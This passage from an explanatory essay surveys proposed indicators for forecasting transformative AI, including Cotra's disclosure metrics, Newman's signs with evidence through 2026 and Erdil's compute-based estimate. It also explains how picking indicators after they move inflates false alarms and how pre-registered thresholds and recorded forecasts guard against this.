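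Cotra also ranks the speed of AI research first, but she wants companies to disclose it. She would track the fraction of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because a person who checks every change can still slow the work. She would also track how much decision-making companies hand over to AI. She would rather companies publish these figures than report them confidentially to a government agency, since a small agency might not interpret the evidence quickly or persuade others to act on it.

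*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes that experts map which advances in AI depend on which others. A good "canary", or early warning sign, is a milestone that opens the way to many later ones. Because the map is based on causes and not just trends, experts can use it to identify a useful indicator before there is any data to extrapolate. However, the method is only as good as the map, and AI could become transformative by a path that the map leaves out.

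Several of Newman's signs have appeared. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

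| Sign | Proposed by | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high scores on the hardest tests | Newman | Present in mathematics |
| Data-centre spending keeps multiplying | Newman | Present; four companies planned a 77% rise in investment |
| Wide use of AI agents | Newman | Partial; a minority of large firms |
| Success at tasks without clear answers | Newman | Weak; METR found judgement behind coding |
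| AI speeds up AI research | Newman and Cotra | Partial; METR's estimate for Anthropic is hard to verify |
| AI trusted with higher-level decisions | Cotra | Partial; Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, none of it without supervision |

The signs that have clearly appeared are spending and performance on tasks with checkable answers. Newman's slow future also includes impressive test scores, so FrontierMath does little to distinguish it from the fast one. Progress on tasks without clear answers would distinguish them better, but the evidence is weakest for those tasks. The speed-up at Anthropic is harder to assign to either future, because AI could double the pace of people looking for new ideas even in the slow one.

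All these lists may overlook important abilities that AI does not yet have. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that forecasters tend to picture future AI as a better version of today's. It reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which does not mention programming, mathematics or image generation. An index built from that table would have missed the abilities that now matter most. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do passably. For other tasks, he thinks forecasters should estimate how much computing power and data AI would need, using the human brain as a guide.

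In his own estimate, Erdil assumes that the total computing needed to find methods as good as the brain's lies between what developers have used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. That range covers 15 factors of ten. If the required amount is equally likely to fall within each, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then suggests that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse methods with more computing power. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all 15 factors are equally likely. But the approach lets forecasters use total computing power as an indicator for abilities that no test can yet measure.

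### Choosing a series after it has moved

Someone who follows many indicators will usually find one that has moved. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose a forecaster picks a single indicator in advance. It fires 75% of the time when a transformation is coming and 5% of the time otherwise, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 15 and raises a prior of 20% to 79%. Now suppose someone searches all 20 indicators and presents one that fired. At least one would fire 64% of the time even with no transformation coming, so the alarm multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.64, or 1.6, and raises the same prior to at most 28%. The chart may be identical in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless they know how many other series the author looked at.

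Forecasters can guard against false alarms by publishing the whole list of indicators, with a threshold for each, before the data arrive, and then counting how many cross their thresholds. With 20 independent indicators, four or more false alarms in the same year would occur less than 2% of the time, though such clusters are more common when the indicators are related. The Stanford lab uses fixed cut-offs and reports every score, including the neutral ones. Newman also chose his signs in advance, which makes the ones that came true more impressive, but he gave few numerical thresholds, so readers can disagree about whether use of agents is "widespread" yet.

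Recorded forecasts provide a further check. Cotra recommends the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters what will happen over the next six months, year and five years. The questions are practical, such as whether companies will say they are hiring more slowly because of AI. Participants explain their reasoning, so people can later see which view of AI led to better predictions.
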